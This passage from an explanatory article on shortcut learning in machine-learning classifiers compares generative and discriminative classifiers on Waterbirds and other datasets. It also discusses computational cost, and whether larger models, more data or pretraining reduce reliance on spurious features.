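The generative classifiers came first on all five datasets, but their margin on the celebrity dataset was tiny. On the comments dataset, average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%, a large loss for an eight-point gain in worst-group accuracy. The image models also used a pretrained component to compress the pictures. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple one fitted to each dataset, the Waterbirds figure fell to 61.7%. That is still nearly twice the best discriminative result, but well below what DFR achieves with a pretrained network and group labels.

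Classification also takes a lot of computation. The diffusion models used 100 noise samples for each class, so a picture with two possible classes took 200 passes through a network of 395 million parameters. A ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, needs one pass. The satellite task has 62 classes and took about 8,200 passes per picture, even with a procedure that used extra samples only for the five most likely classes. Li and colleagues say that classification currently takes too much computation to be practical. Training is less of an obstacle, taking about three days on one graphics processor.

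A generative classifier cannot solve the first cow example either. If it learned p(x | y) perfectly, Bayes' rule would give the same log-odds as before, 2.20·s + 2.94·b, and it would still classify a cow on sand as a camel. It can help when the intended feature is enough to determine the answer but a discriminative model fails to learn that feature. Li and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. A simple generative classifier did not use the shortcut after as few as 16 examples when the core feature was very reliable, but it did worse than the discriminative one when the core feature was four times as noisy.

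### Larger models and more varied data

Some researchers expect shortcuts to matter less as models and datasets grow, and results from pretraining give this view some support. With ERM, networks pretrained on ImageNet reached 60.0% and 72.6% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group in two studies, while networks that Li and colleagues trained from random weights reached 32.2%. The studies tuned their networks differently, but the gap is large. Gemini-3-Pro, a recent multimodal model, gained about twice as much from being given the images as its predecessor did.

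Increasing model size alone has not reliably reduced reliance on shortcuts. Li and colleagues found no improvement on Waterbirds or the tumour slides from using the much deeper ResNet-152 instead of ResNet-50, and on satellite images only the first increase in size helped. Larger generative classifiers did better on satellite images and comments, but on tumour slides from a new hospital, a model 5.5 times as large did worse than the small one. Shaib and colleagues found that the language models they studied depended on sentence templates at least as much with 13 billion parameters as with 1 billion.

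More data from the same source can be enough to reduce reliance on a shortcut if the intended feature always predicts the correct label and the data include some exceptions to the shortcut. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, the shortcut was wrong in 10% of examples and the intended feature was nearly perfect. Logistic regression relied heavily on the shortcut at first but largely stopped after thousands of examples. More data will not help if the intended feature is unreliable, as in the first cow example.

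More varied training data can include pictures with less informative backgrounds. It can also raise test scores by leaving fewer inputs unfamiliar, without changing how a model handles the ones that are. That may be enough for someone who only needs the system to work on common kinds of input. But most web photographs of waterbirds still show them near water, so collecting more does not remove a correlation that exists in the world. Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial vision-language models with very varied training data, and the models could still answer some questions about pictures without being given the pictures.

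A broadly trained model can also learn a shortcut during later, narrower training, as the pretrained Waterbirds networks did. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on the celebrity photographs, pretraining helped but did not close most of the gap with their generative classifier.

In the DFR experiment, broad pretraining probably supplied good features for birds, and 532 balanced pictures were then enough to make the last layer use them. Choosing those pictures still required knowing that the background was the problem.
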